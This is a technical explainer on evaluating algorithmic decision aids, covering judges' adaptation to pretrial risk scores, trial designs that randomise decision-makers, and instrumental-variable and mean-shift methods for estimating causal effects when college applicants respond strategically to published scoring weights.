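| Manager alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Algorithm A alone | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Algorithm B alone | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Manager with A | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Manager with B | 76 | 16 | 92 |

B is the better adviser for this manager, but a manager who always followed the advice would do much better with A.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They randomly assigned participants to get advice from different algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure, beating both people without advice and the best algorithm on its own. Such results are uncommon, since McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles in which only 16 found that people with an algorithm's help beat both the algorithm and people alone.

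A designer who doesn't know how managers will respond to recommendations could randomise them. For each type of applicant, the designer would then choose the recommendation that led to the best average outcome, whether or not managers followed it. But random recommendations are often bad, and managers who notice this may stop paying attention to them. Their responses in the trial could therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a good algorithm's recommendations.

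### Judges who learn from repeated advice

In Dane County, the same judicial officers decided cases with and without the PSA. If they learned from the printouts to worry more about old convictions, they might do so in every case. Their decisions without a printout would then no longer reflect how they decided before the experiment, and the comparison would understate the PSA's effect. Imai and colleagues tested for this carry-over and found none, but the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect it.

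*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design and judges' biases could change its results. The simulations relied on assumptions about how judges respond, so they show only what could go wrong. Some evidence on judges' responses comes from real courts in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found that judges used risk scores less over time after the state introduced them for sentencing.

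In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue that randomising case by case generally gives the wrong answer when people adapt. They reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this issue.

In one of their models, doctors grow more willing to agree with an algorithm as they use it. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time. Seeing its advice for the first time raises the chance that a doctor agrees with it by 10 points, and a long history of advice on every case adds another 20. Agreeing is right 80% of the time and disagreeing only 20%, so each additional point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.6 points. Full use of the algorithm would therefore raise accuracy by (10 + 20) × 0.6 = 18 points. A trial that shows advice in half the cases builds up only half as much experience, so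 it finds (10 + 10) × 0.6 = 12 points. In general, the long-run bias in this model is

$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta$$

where p is the share of cases with advice, μ is the algorithm's accuracy and β is the additional agreement that comes with full experience. If doctors instead lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes, the trial overstates the long-run benefit.

This matters because institutions usually want to know what will happen if they use the algorithm in every case. Dane County was due to start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

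Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases, in what they call a stepped double wedge design. Some people always get advice and some never do. Others start getting it at randomly chosen times, and a fourth group begins with advice and loses it at randomly chosen times. At each point in the trial, researchers can then estimate four effects:

| Effect | People compared |
|---|---|
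| Global | Advice on every case so far, against no advice ever |
| Immediate | First advice now, against no advice ever |
| Habituation | Advice on every case so far, against first advice now |
| Skilling | Advice on every earlier case but not now, against no advice ever |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If the immediate effect is harmful but habituation is beneficial, training people before they use the algorithm on real cases could help. A negative skilling effect means people decide worse without the algorithm after using it than if they had never used it.

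The design needs many decision-makers. A trial with five periods has ten different schedules, so it requires at least ten people, and precise estimates require far more. In simulations of the model with growing agreement, the new design had a larger typical error than case-by-case randomisation until there were about 175 decision-makers, even when experience had a strong effect. When the effect was weak, the threshold was nearly 3,700. A county with only a few judges hearing bail cases cannot reach these numbers. Wang and Baiocchi note that if only the global effect matters, assigning each person to always or never get advice is more efficient. Even that requires a reasonable number of judges, who must not influence one another's view of the algorithm.

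## College admissions with a published scoring rule that changes

Applicants can adapt to an algorithm that scores them, just as judges can adapt to an algorithm's advice. If a college announces that test scores will count for more, some applicants will spend more time preparing for the test. This is a strategic response, a change that people make to their own features because they know the selection rule. Such changes spoil a comparison of applicants just above and just below a cut-off, as in the hospital case. But the college controls the scoring rule that causes them, so they can help answer a different question.

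The earlier cases mostly concerned the effect of selection. Here the college wants to estimate the causal coefficients θ*, which show, for example, whether a higher test score would itself raise a student's later college grades.

### How applicants respond to the weights

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, model a college that publishes a weight for each feature. The college multiplies each applicant's features by the weights θ and adds them up to predict the applicant's college grades. An applicant's features are

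$$x=b+\mathcal{E}a$$

where b is the baseline they would reach without extra effort, a lists their effort on activities such as studying or test preparation, and the matrix ℰ converts effort into higher features. Their college grades are

$$y=x^{\top}\theta^*+o$$

where o covers everything else that affects college grades, such as family support. An applicant's hidden background influences b, ℰ and o.

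In the model, applicants know the weights and want a high predicted grade, but effort costs them half the sum of its squares. They therefore choose a to maximise

$$\theta^{\top}(b+\mathcal{E}a)-\tfrac12\lVert a\rVert^2$$

One more unit of effort on an activity raises the prediction by that activity's entry in ℰᵀθ and costs an extra a. The applicant stops when the two are equal, at a = ℰᵀθ, so

$$x=b+\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^{\top}\theta$$

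The conversion matrix appears twice because it affects both how much an applicant gains from an hour of study and how many hours the applicant studies. An applicant who gains twice as much per hour has reason to study twice as long, and so improves four times as much.

### Why ordinary regression fails

A college could regress its students' grades on their test scores and school grades. With many students, this gives

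$$\theta^*+\operatorname{Var}(x)^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(x,o)$$

The second term is a bias, and it is zero only if recorded features are uncorrelated with the other causes of college grades. Suppose half of the applicants come from advantaged backgrounds and have an average test score of 1,000, average school grades of 2.2 and an average o of 1.5. The other half have an average test score of 800, average school grades of 1.8 and an average o of 0.5. Test scores have no effect on college grades, and each point of school grades adds 0.5 to college grades.

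The advantaged group then averages 2.6 in college and the disadvantaged group 1.4. Even an analyst who knew the effect of school grades would attribute only 0.2 of this gap to them. The remaining 1.0 would look like the effect of 200 test points, although it comes entirely from background.

### Scoring weights as an instrument

Harris and colleagues propose using the published weights as an instrument for applicants' features. Relevance holds if applicants respond to the weights. The exclusion restriction holds in the model because the weights do not appear in the equation for college grades, so they can affect grades only by changing recorded features. Independence requires the college to choose the weights without regard to the hidden backgrounds of the applicants who will face them, for example by drawing the weights at random. The model assumes that a feature has the same effect on everyone,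 an older assumption that it uses in place of monotonicity.

The estimate takes two regressions and a division:

1. Regress applicants' features on the weights. The slopes form a matrix Ω, the average of ℰℰᵀ.
2. Regress college grades on the weights. The slopes are λ = Ωθ*, because the weights change grades only through the features.
3. Compute θ* as Ω⁻¹λ.

This is the ratio estimator for several features at once, a form of two-stage least squares. In the example, suppose a weight of 1 on a feature leads applicants to put in enough effort to raise it by 1, with test scores measured in hundreds of points.

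| Weights (test, school grades) | Average test score | Average school grades | Average college grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | 2 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 3 | 2.5 |

Compared with the first row, weights of (1, 0) raise test scores by 1 and leave college grades unchanged. Weights of (0, 1) raise school grades by 1 and college grades by 0.5. The estimated coefficients are therefore (0, 0.5), which is correct. Background cancels out of these comparisons because each rule applies to the same mix of applicants. The college needs all three rows, since the last two alone would show only that the coefficients differ by 0.5. In general, it needs at least one more rule than there are features.

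Effort often improves several features at once. Suppose a weight of 1 on the test also raises school grades by 0.4, because the same revision helps with both, and a weight of 1 on school grades also raises test scores by 0.4. The weight on the test now raises college grades by 0.2. The matrix division still gives (0, 0.5), because it uses both equations, θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ = 0.2 and 0.4θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.5. Dividing the 0.2 by the rise in test scores alone would wrongly suggest that test scores affect college grades. As with the pooled A/B tests, the matrix division fails only if both features always change in the same proportion.

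Harris and colleagues show that a college that wants its students to do as well as possible should publish the weights that maximise θᵀλ, which may differ from the coefficients. With λ = (0.2, 0.5), and weights whose squares must sum to 1, the best choice is about (0.37, 0.93). This raises college grades by 0.54, compared with 0.50 if only school grades count. Rewarding test scores helps even though they have no effect on college grades, because students who prepare for the test also improve their school grades.

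### A test on simulated applicants

Harris and colleagues tested the method on data they simulated to resemble the records of 1,000 real students. They set the true coefficients to (0, 0.5) and gave the advantaged and disadvantaged groups the averages in the example above. Disadvantaged applicants also gained less from the same effort. In each of 10 runs, 5,000 applicants arrived one at a time, and each faced a new randomly drawn rule.

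Ordinary regression estimated that 100 test points add about 0.05 to college grades, and more data did not remove this error. The error is smaller than in the two-group example because test scores also vary widely within each group. The error of the instrumental estimate shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of applicants, so quadrupling the applicants halved it.

These results confirm the algebra, but no real college would set its weights the way the simulated one did. Harris and colleagues describe the weights as "a reasonable assessment rule with slight perturbations", yet they drew the test weight from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and, apparently, a standard deviation of 10. About 46% of applicants would then have faced a rule that penalised high test scores, and would have tried to lower theirs. The simulation also records college grades for every applicant,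 including those a real college would have rejected.

### How much to vary the weights

A college that varied its weights less would need more applicants. Harris and colleagues prove that if the college draws each weight independently with variance σ², the error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sigma^2\sqrt{T}}$$

where m is the number of features and T the number of applicants, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case limit, and the usual standard error is less sensitive to σ. In the one-for-one example, o has a standard deviation of about 0.54 if it also varies by 0.2 within each group. With weights that vary by 0.1 and 5,000 applicants, the standard error of each coefficient is 0.54/(0.1 × √5,000), or about 0.08. Varying the weights by 0.2 would halve it, and so would 20,000 applicants.

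These figures assume that each applicant faces a separate rule. Most colleges could publish only one rule a year, so the rule's effect would be mixed with the effects of anything else that happened that year. If professors grade more generously by 0.2 in the year the college uses the weights (0, 1), the estimated effect of school grades is 0.7 instead of 0.5. More years of data would reduce this problem, but more applicants in the same year would not. The college could also publish different rules in different regions in the same year.

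Random weights can seem unfair. An applicant who scores 200 points above average gets a predicted grade 0.2 higher if the test weight is 0.3 instead of 0.2, which could decide whether they get in. Harris and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest keeping the variance of the weights at an acceptable level, which makes the estimates less precise.

They also argue that using θ* as the weights is fair in one important sense. Two applicants get the same prediction if they have the same starting values, and the same ability to improve, on the features that affect college grades. Other weights can break this rule. Suppose two applicants differ only in that one can afford test coaching. With a test weight of 0.25, the coached applicant gains 100 points and a predicted grade 0.25 higher. With a weight of 0.5, the same applicant gains 200 points and a predicted grade 1.0 higher, although the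 two applicants would do equally well in college. By this definition, a college must therefore treat some applicants unfairly while it experiments to find θ*.

### Weights retrained on past applicants

Colleges that already change their weights could apply the method to old records without running an experiment. These weights usually come from retraining the scoring model on earlier applicants, which does not in itself violate independence. If each year's applicants come from the same population, the backgrounds of last year's applicants, which influenced the new weights, don't help predict the backgrounds of this year's.

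The problem arises when the applicant population changes. Suppose the share of advantaged applicants has been rising for years, and retraining has raised the test weight along with it. Between two years, the share rises by 10 percentage points and the weight by 0.2. The change in applicants' backgrounds alone raises average test scores by 20 points and average college grades by 0.1 (leaving aside a small change in school grades). Extra effort raises test scores by another 20 points. Dividing 0.1 by the total rise of 40 points gives an estimate that 100 test points raise college grades by 0.25, when the true effect is zero.

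The rule can also change who applies. If a high test weight attracts applicants from schools with good test coaching, independence fails even when the college draws the weights at random. One remedy is to assign rules to whole high schools and follow all their students, including those who never apply.

Retraining may also stop producing useful variation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulate a decision-maker who retrains repeatedly while people adapt. The weight on the most easily changed behaviour starts at 3.04 and falls to 0.06 after the first retraining. It is 0.17 after the second and third, and rises only to 0.32 by the hundredth. Nearly all the variation comes from the first few rules, which also predict worst.

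### Effort that changes unrecorded traits

The model of Harris and colleagues keeps background fixed, but effort may also change unrecorded traits. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, give the example of a car insurer that knows whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. A motorcycle licence and defensive driving each improve safety by 1 per unit, while owning a car or driving a minivan has no effect.

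Buying a new car makes customers drive more defensively, by 2 units, because they want to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle makes them less defensive by 2 units, because they develop a taste for thrills. If the insurer publishes rules that reward one feature at a time with a weight of 1, it observes these changes:

| Rewarded feature | Change in the feature | Change in safety | Ratio | True coefficient |
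|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | +1 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The exclusion restriction fails because the rule also affects safety through defensive driving, and the ratio for the licence has the wrong sign. More data would not help, as Harris and colleagues show with a case in which an unrecorded trait always equals the recorded feature. The data would be the same whether each had an effect of 1 or the recorded feature had an effect of 2 and the unrecorded trait had none.

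Shavit and colleagues propose that the insurer instead look directly for the rule that improves outcomes most. The insurer first measures average safety with no published rule. It then publishes rules that each reward a single feature, either one after another or all at once to different groups of customers, and records how much each rule changes safety. It rescales these changes, (2, 0, −1), so that their squares sum to 1, and uses the results, about (0.89, 0, −0.45), as the weights. This rule improves safety by 2.24, compared with 2 for rewarding car ownership alone. It penalises motorcycle licences, although a licence in itself makes a driver safer.

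The method runs only the second of the two regressions above, the one of outcomes on weights. Like a simple comparison of two chatbot versions, it includes every effect of the rule, so it doesn't need the exclusion restriction. However, the insurer makes worse predictions during the trial and must wait for outcomes after each rule. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend it for outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, rather than long-term professional success.

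Their algorithm for estimating θ* itself works only if the decision-maker can see every feature that affects the outcome. Ordinary regression is then unbiased, and the published rules make the estimates more precise by spreading out people's features.

Harris and colleagues argue that their model suits college admissions because applicants cannot easily change their socioeconomic background. This is reasonable for family income but less so for study habits. If a student who works for better school grades also learns to plan their time, and this adds 0.2 to their college grades, the estimated coefficient is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The college can still use 0.7 to predict what happens if it rewards school grades more. But if high schools marked more generously, students would get higher grades without learning to plan their time.

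### Effects that differ between applicants

The model assumes that each feature has a linear effect that is the same for everyone. Suppose 100 more test points add 0.2 to the college grades of students who score below 1,000 but nothing to the grades of students who score above it. If the changes in weights change test scores by the same total number of points on each side of 1,000, the estimate is 0.1 per 100 points, which is wrong for both groups. The estimate can still guide small changes to the rule, provided the same kinds of students respond.

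Analysts can fit a curve instead of a line if the weights vary enough to trace it. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), identifying the curve also requires additive noise, meaning that hidden causes shift the outcome but do not change the effect of the treatment. This assumption would fail if students from supportive families benefited more than others from the same improvement in school grades.

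When effects differ between people, the estimate counts applicants more if their school grades respond more to the weights. Suppose a weight of 1 raises school grades by 1.5 points for half of the applicants and by 0.5 for the other half. Each extra point raises college grades by 0.6 in the first half and by 0.2 in the second, so the average effect is 0.4. But the weight raises college grades by 0.5 on average and school grades by 1, so the estimate is 0.5. As with a local average treatment effect, applicants who are certain of a place and make no extra effort do not count at all.

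### Applicants who misread the rule

Harris and colleagues caution that researchers should check whether applicants know the rule, respond rationally and face quadratic costs before relying on the estimates. This is stricter than necessary for estimating the coefficients. Suppose half of the applicants never look at the weights. A weight of 1 on school grades then raises school grades by 0.5 on average and college grades by 0.25, so the ratio is still 0.5. The standard error doubles, but the estimate isn't biased, because the first regression measures how applicants actually respond. Misreading the rule does more harm if applicants react to every change in the same way, perhaps by studying harder for everything, because the features then always change together.

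There is evidence that people respond to such rules. Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned payments for particular behaviours, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, and measured how much the behaviours changed. This measurement corresponds to the first of the two regressions. Participants changed outgoing messages and calls more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls.

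The researchers also paid people whose phone use looked like that of, say, a high earner. Telling participants the rule reduced accuracy by 23% on average for standard prediction models, and by about 8% for a model that accounted for the estimated difficulty of changing each behaviour. The researchers did not need the second regression because they assumed that phone habits do not affect the outcome, so making more calls, for example, would not make anyone richer.

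Organisations often explain only part of a rule, which can hurt applicants. Suppose a simplified explanation suggests that 100 more test points would add 0.4 to an applicant's score, when the real gain is 0.1. If the applicant values the time and money needed for a preparation course at 0.3, the course looks worthwhile but leaves them 0.2 worse off. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified model can be safe for all applicants, however much time or money a change takes, only if it never overstates the gain from a change that improves their result. They note that popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this. It is safer to recommend a specific change and give the exact score it would lead to, so applicants can judge whether the change is worth making.

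Tailored explanations depend on an applicant's features, and therefore on their background, so a researcher should not use them as instruments. The researcher can still use the randomly drawn weights behind the explanations.

### Estimating the cost of adapting

If a college or bank publishes its rule in advance, it sees applicants' features only after they have adapted to the rule. Someone who always had good records can then look the same as someone who worked hard to improve them, even though the two would respond differently to a new rule. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, propose that the organisation reveal information about the rule only after people apply.

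In their main example, a customer applies for a loan, and the bank records the customer's original features. If it rejects the application, it recommends at least two possible changes and gives the chance of approval after each. The customer makes one of these changes or none, and can then reapply. The model assumes that customers choose whatever maximises

$$\pi(x)-\alpha\,d(x,x^b)$$

where π(x) is the chance of approval with features x, and d is the burden of getting there from the original features xᵇ. The bank knows d, which is the same for everyone. It does not know α, which measures how much the burden matters to a particular customer.

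We can infer a range for α from a customer's choice. Suppose a customer has a 20% chance of approval now. Paying off some debt has a burden of 1 and raises the chance to 50%, while paying off more has a burden of 3 and raises it to 80%. The smaller change is better than none if 0.5 − α > 0.2, and better than the larger one if 0.5 − α > 0.8 − 3α, so a customer who chooses it has an α between 0.15 and 0.3.

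| Customer's choice | Range for α | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off more debt | below 0.15 | 30% |
| Pay off some debt | 0.15 to 0.30 | 40% |
| Change nothing | above 0.30 | 30% |

Vo and colleagues assume that the logarithm of α has a normal distribution, with a mean that depends on the customer's original features. They fit this distribution by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. If all the customers in the table have the same original features, the best fit has a median α of about 0.21. The bank can use this to predict responses to a rule it has never tried. For example, if paying off some debt raised the chance of approval to 60% instead of 50%, the share of customers who change nothing would fall from 30% to about 17%.

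To estimate the profit from a new rule, the bank combines these predicted responses with data on how profitable loans are to customers with given features. If the costs are correct, the estimate becomes accurate in large samples when either the profit model is right or the old rule gave every relevant combination of features and decisions some chance of occurring. In the researchers' simulations, adding more customers did not correct estimates based on the wrong costs.

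The researchers also simulated 1,000 customers who might pick a change at random when no recommendation was worth the cost. They dropped customers who made changes outside the recommended set, which caused bias because those customers tended to have high costs. The bias shrank as the sample grew, but only because the number of customers who might pick at random stayed at 1,000. If they were a fixed share of the sample, the bias would remain.

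The method does not account for hidden background. Vo and colleagues assume that anything unrecorded affects profit only through chance events after the decision, such as an unexpected loss of income. This assumption rules out the link between features and background that makes ordinary regression fail in the admissions example. They suggest that inferring customers' costs from their choices might eventually help to adjust for hidden traits too.

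The first application also shows a customer's original features only if the customer has not already guessed the rule. This may be realistic for a new kind of loan, but college applicants have usually spent years working on the test scores and grades they expect colleges to reward.

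## College admissions when grades are known only for admitted students

Harris and colleagues use published scoring weights as an instrument for applicants' features, and their method needs the college grades of everyone who applied. But a real college has grades only for the students it admitted. Vo, Aadil and colleagues show that the method then gives wrong answers in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2024). They also prove that a college can still recover the causal coefficients if it ranks its applicants and changes all its weights by the same factor.

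Computer scientists call this kind of data "apple tasting", because a buyer learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) studies how to choose among applicants who adapt to the selection rule when outcomes are known only for those selected. Vo and colleagues study how changing students' features would affect their grades.

### Why the weights stop working as an instrument

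Suppose 100 people apply, 25 of each type in this table. The features are those applicants would have without extra effort. Test scores are in hundreds of points, and o stands for all other causes of college grades.

| Background | Test score | School grades | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Advantaged | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Disadvantaged | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Disadvantaged | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |

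As in the previous section, test scores have no effect on college grades, and each point of school grades adds 0.5. A weight of 1 on a feature leads every applicant to raise that feature by 1. The college admits the 50 applicants with the highest scores, and these are the averages for the students it admits:

| Weights (test, school grades) | Students admitted | Test score | School grades | o | College grades |
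|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | All the advantaged | 11 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (1, 1) | All the advantaged | 11 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| (0, 1) | All with better school grades | 9 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.50 |

Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises school grades by 1 and college grades by 0.5, which gives the right coefficient for school grades. Moving from (0, 1) to (1, 1) raises test scores by 200 points, lowers school grades by 0.5 and raises college grades by 0.25. The fall in school grades should have lowered college grades by 0.25, so an analyst would credit the higher test scores with a gain of 0.5, or 0.25 per 100 points. The true effect of test scores is zero, and college grades rose because the college replaced 25 disadvantaged students with advantaged ones. The college also has the average features of all applicants, but using them gives the same wrong answer of 0.25.

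If the college draws its weights at random, they are unrelated to background among all applicants but related to it among admitted students, because a heavier test weight brings in more advantaged students. This bias from conditioning on selection violates independence. Vo and colleagues explain that treating admission as a second treatment alongside the features does not avoid the bias, because the data include only admitted students and the average of their hidden causes still depends on the weights.

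They also checked that the problem comes from selection rather than the smaller amount of data. In a simulation based on Harris and colleagues' simulation, they kept the college grades of only a quarter of the applicants. Two-stage least squares converged to the true coefficients when they chose this quarter at random, but to the wrong values when they chose the applicants with the highest predicted grades.

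### Ranking selection

The solution requires the college to use ranking selection, which means selecting by an applicant's position among all applicants rather than by a fixed score. In the formal definition, the chance of admission for an applicant with features x is

$$\delta_\theta(x)=P\big(X^{\top}\theta\le x^{\top}\theta\big)$$

An applicant's probability of admission is the share of applicants, all facing the same weights θ, whose scores are no higher than theirs. Someone who scores better than 70% of the others gets in with probability 0.7. Under this definition a college admits half of its applicants on average, but the result also holds for other rules that depend only on rank. In their simulations, Vo and colleagues use the more familiar rule of admitting a fixed share of applicants from the top.

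### Local exogeneity

Suppose the college publishes weights θ′ in one round of admissions and θ = kθ′ in another, where k is a positive number. Local exogeneity is the result that the hidden causes then have the same average among the students admitted in each round, so they cancel in the difference between rounds. The proof has four steps.

1. Everyone makes the same effort. In the model, an applicant's features are x = b + ℰℰᵀθ, where b is the baseline without effort and ℰ converts effort into features. Vo and colleagues assume that ℰ is the same for everyone, so all applicants in a round improve by the same amount. An applicant's score is therefore bᵀθ + θᵀℰℰᵀθ. The second term is identical for all applicants, so ranking them by score is the same as ranking them by bᵀθ, their score without effort.
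2. Multiplying the weights by k multiplies every bᵀθ′ by k. This leaves the order unchanged, so a person with a given baseline has the same chance of admission in both rounds.
3. If both rounds draw applicants from the same population, the admitted students have the same distribution of baselines. They also have the same distribution of o, because o affects admission only through its link with the baseline.
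4. Average college grades among admitted students are their average features times θ*, plus the average of o. Subtracting one round from the other removes o:

$$E[Y_t\mid W_t=1]-E[Y_{t'}\mid W_{t'}=1]=\big(E[X_t\mid W_t=1]-E[X_{t'}\mid W_{t'}=1]\big)^{\top}\theta^*$$

Here W = 1 means admission, and t and t′ are the two rounds. Everything in the equation except θ* is an average over admitted students, which the college can compute from its own records.

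Two pairs of rounds are enough in the example:

| Weights | Test score | School grades | o | College grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 11 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| (2, 2) | 12 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| (1, 0) | 11 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (2, 0) | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Doubling (1, 1) raises both features by 1 and college grades by 0.5, so θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.5. Doubling (1, 0) raises test scores by 1 but changes neither the other feature nor college grades, so θ₁ = 0. This gives the correct coefficients, (0, 0.5).

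Every row still has selection bias, since the average o is 1.5 among admitted students and 1.0 among all applicants. This does no harm because the bias is equal within each pair, and it can differ between pairs. With weights of (0, 1) and (0, 2), for instance, the average o would be 1.0 in both rounds, and that pair would also give a correct equation.

### What the theorem requires in practice

The factor k must differ from 1, because otherwise both sides of the equation are zero. It must also be positive, because a negative factor would reverse the ranking. Halving the weights works as well as doubling them.

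Each pair of rules gives one equation, so the college needs pairs in as many independent directions as there are features. Tripling (1, 1) after doubling it adds no new equation. Two features therefore require four rules, and ten features require 20. The method of Harris and colleagues requires three and 11, respectively. A college that publishes one rule a year would need 20 years to cover ten features.

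The applicants must come from the same population in both rounds of a pair. Suppose the share of advantaged applicants rises from 50% to 60% between a round with weights (0, 1) and one with weights (0, 2). The average o among admitted students rises from 1.0 to 1.1, and college grades rise by 0.6 instead of 0.5. Combined with the correct equation θ₁ = 0, this gives an estimated effect of 0.6 for school grades.

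The college must also admit the same share each time. If it admits half of the applicants with weights (1, 0) and three quarters with weights (2, 0), all the additional students are disadvantaged. The average test score rises by only a third of a point, and college grades fall by a third of a point. The estimate would be that 100 more test points lower college grades by 1.0.

A fixed passing score fails for a similar reason, as a short derivation from the same model shows. Suppose the passing score is c, and write g for θ′ᵀℰℰᵀθ′, the amount that effort adds to everyone's score under the original weights. After the college multiplies the weights by k, an applicant passes if

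$$b^{\top}\theta'\ \ge\ \frac{c}{k}-kg$$

With a positive passing score, the right-hand side falls as k rises, so larger weights admit people with weaker baselines. In the example, a passing score of 9.5 with weights (1, 0) admits the advantaged, who score 11, and rejects the disadvantaged, who score 9. With weights (2, 0), the two groups score 24 and 20, so everyone passes. The average features of admitted students happen to be the same in both rounds, yet college grades fall by 0.5, and no coefficients could explain that drop. Doubling the passing score to 19 would not prevent this, because the extra effort still lifts the disadvantaged above it.

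A selective college with a fixed number of places and a steady number of applicants avoids this problem automatically. To avoid it, a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff score would have to keep adjusting the cutoff so that the same share of applicants passed, which amounts to ranking them.

### Mean-shift linear regression

Vo and colleagues call their estimator mean-shift linear regression. For each pair of rounds, the college subtracts the average features of admitted students in one round from those in the other, and does the same for college grades. It then regresses the differences in grades on the differences in features, with one data point per pair.

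The theorem is about averages in a large population. In a small cohort, chance matters too, and the following derivation, which goes beyond the paper, shows that it biases the regression. Suppose test scores are the only feature, their true effect is zero, and the college plans a rise of 1 in each of two pairs. In one pair, the later cohort happens to contain more advantaged students, so test scores rise by 1.2 and college grades by 0.1. In the other pair, the later cohort contains fewer, so test scores rise by 0.8 and college grades fall by 0.1. A regression line through the origin has the slope

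$$\frac{1.2\times 0.1+0.8\times(-0.1)}{1.2^2+0.8^2}\approx 0.02$$

The chance differences in grades cancel, but the regression gives more weight to the pair in which test scores rose more, and that is also the pair with the lucky cohort. Further pairs of this kind would repeat the error. Treating admitted students as independent draws, the bias after many pairs is

$$\frac{C}{V}\cdot\frac{2V/n}{d^2+2V/n}$$

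where n is the number of students admitted each round, d is the planned change in the feature, V is the variance of the baselines among admitted students, and C is their covariance with o. C/V is the bias of an ordinary regression within one round. With C = 0.5 and V = 1, the estimated effect of 100 test points is too high by these amounts:

| Students admitted each round | Planned change of 100 points | Planned change of 10 points |
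|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Small cohorts are therefore a serious problem mainly when the college changes its weights cautiously, as most would want to. Companies that pool many small A/B tests face the same bias, which *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* also attributes to correlated errors in the group averages.

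The college has a simple remedy, because it knows how much it changed the weights. It can use this planned change, z, as an instrument within each pair:

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\sum_p z_p\,\Delta\bar x_p^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_p z_p\,\Delta\bar y_p$$

The sums run over pairs p, and Δx̄ and Δȳ are the differences in average features and grades. This formula is also derived here rather than taken from the paper. The college sets z before anyone applies, so z is unrelated to which cohort is lucky. Local exogeneity implies that the expected difference in o within a pair is zero whatever the value of z, so the chance differences average out as the number of pairs grows. In the two-pair example, z is the same in both pairs, and the estimate is (0.1 − 0.1)/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0, which is correct.

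The weights thus fail as an instrument in a comparison of all rounds, but changes in them work as an instrument within pairs of rounds whose weights are proportional. Randomizing which round in each pair gets the larger weights would also be sensible. Otherwise a steady trend, such as professors marking more generously over time, could look like an effect of the larger weights.

### The simulation

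Vo and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated applicants with the same average scores and backgrounds as the applicants Harris and colleagues used. Each round had 1,000 applicants, and the college admitted the top half. All applicants converted effort into features at the same rate, as the theorem requires, and the college regularly published scaled copies of earlier weights.

As the number of rounds grew, the error of mean-shift linear regression shrank towards zero, but the errors of ordinary regression and two-stage least squares did not. When the college admitted a smaller share of applicants, two-stage least squares became less accurate, while mean-shift linear regression was about as accurate as before. The bias from small cohorts should have been negligible, since the college admitted 500 students a round and varied its weights a great deal. The simulation is therefore a good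 check of the theorem, but a college that could make only small changes would get less accurate estimates.

### Choosing strong students or encouraging effort

A college that knows the causal coefficients still has to decide which weights to use. Harris and colleagues looked for the weights that lead applicants in general to do best in college. A college that cares only about the grades of the students it admits can raise them by choosing students who would do well anyway or by rewarding effort that makes students do better, and it has to use the same set of weights for both.

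The four types of applicants show the conflict. To keep the comparison fair, the squares of the weights sum to 1 in each row:

| Weights (test, school grades) | College grades without effort | Gain from effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.25 | 0.40 | 2.65 |

Rewarding only tests selects advantaged students, who have better prospects, but the effort put into tests is wasted. Rewarding only school grades encourages the most useful effort but admits students with lower average prospects. The compromise in the last row does best. It gives tests a large weight because they reveal an applicant's background, even though they have no effect on college grades.

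Vo and colleagues derive the best compromise for the case in which the prospects of admitted students depend linearly on the weights:

$$\theta^{AO}=\frac{\alpha+\gamma\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^{\top}\theta^*}{\lVert\alpha+\gamma\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^{\top}\theta^*\rVert}$$

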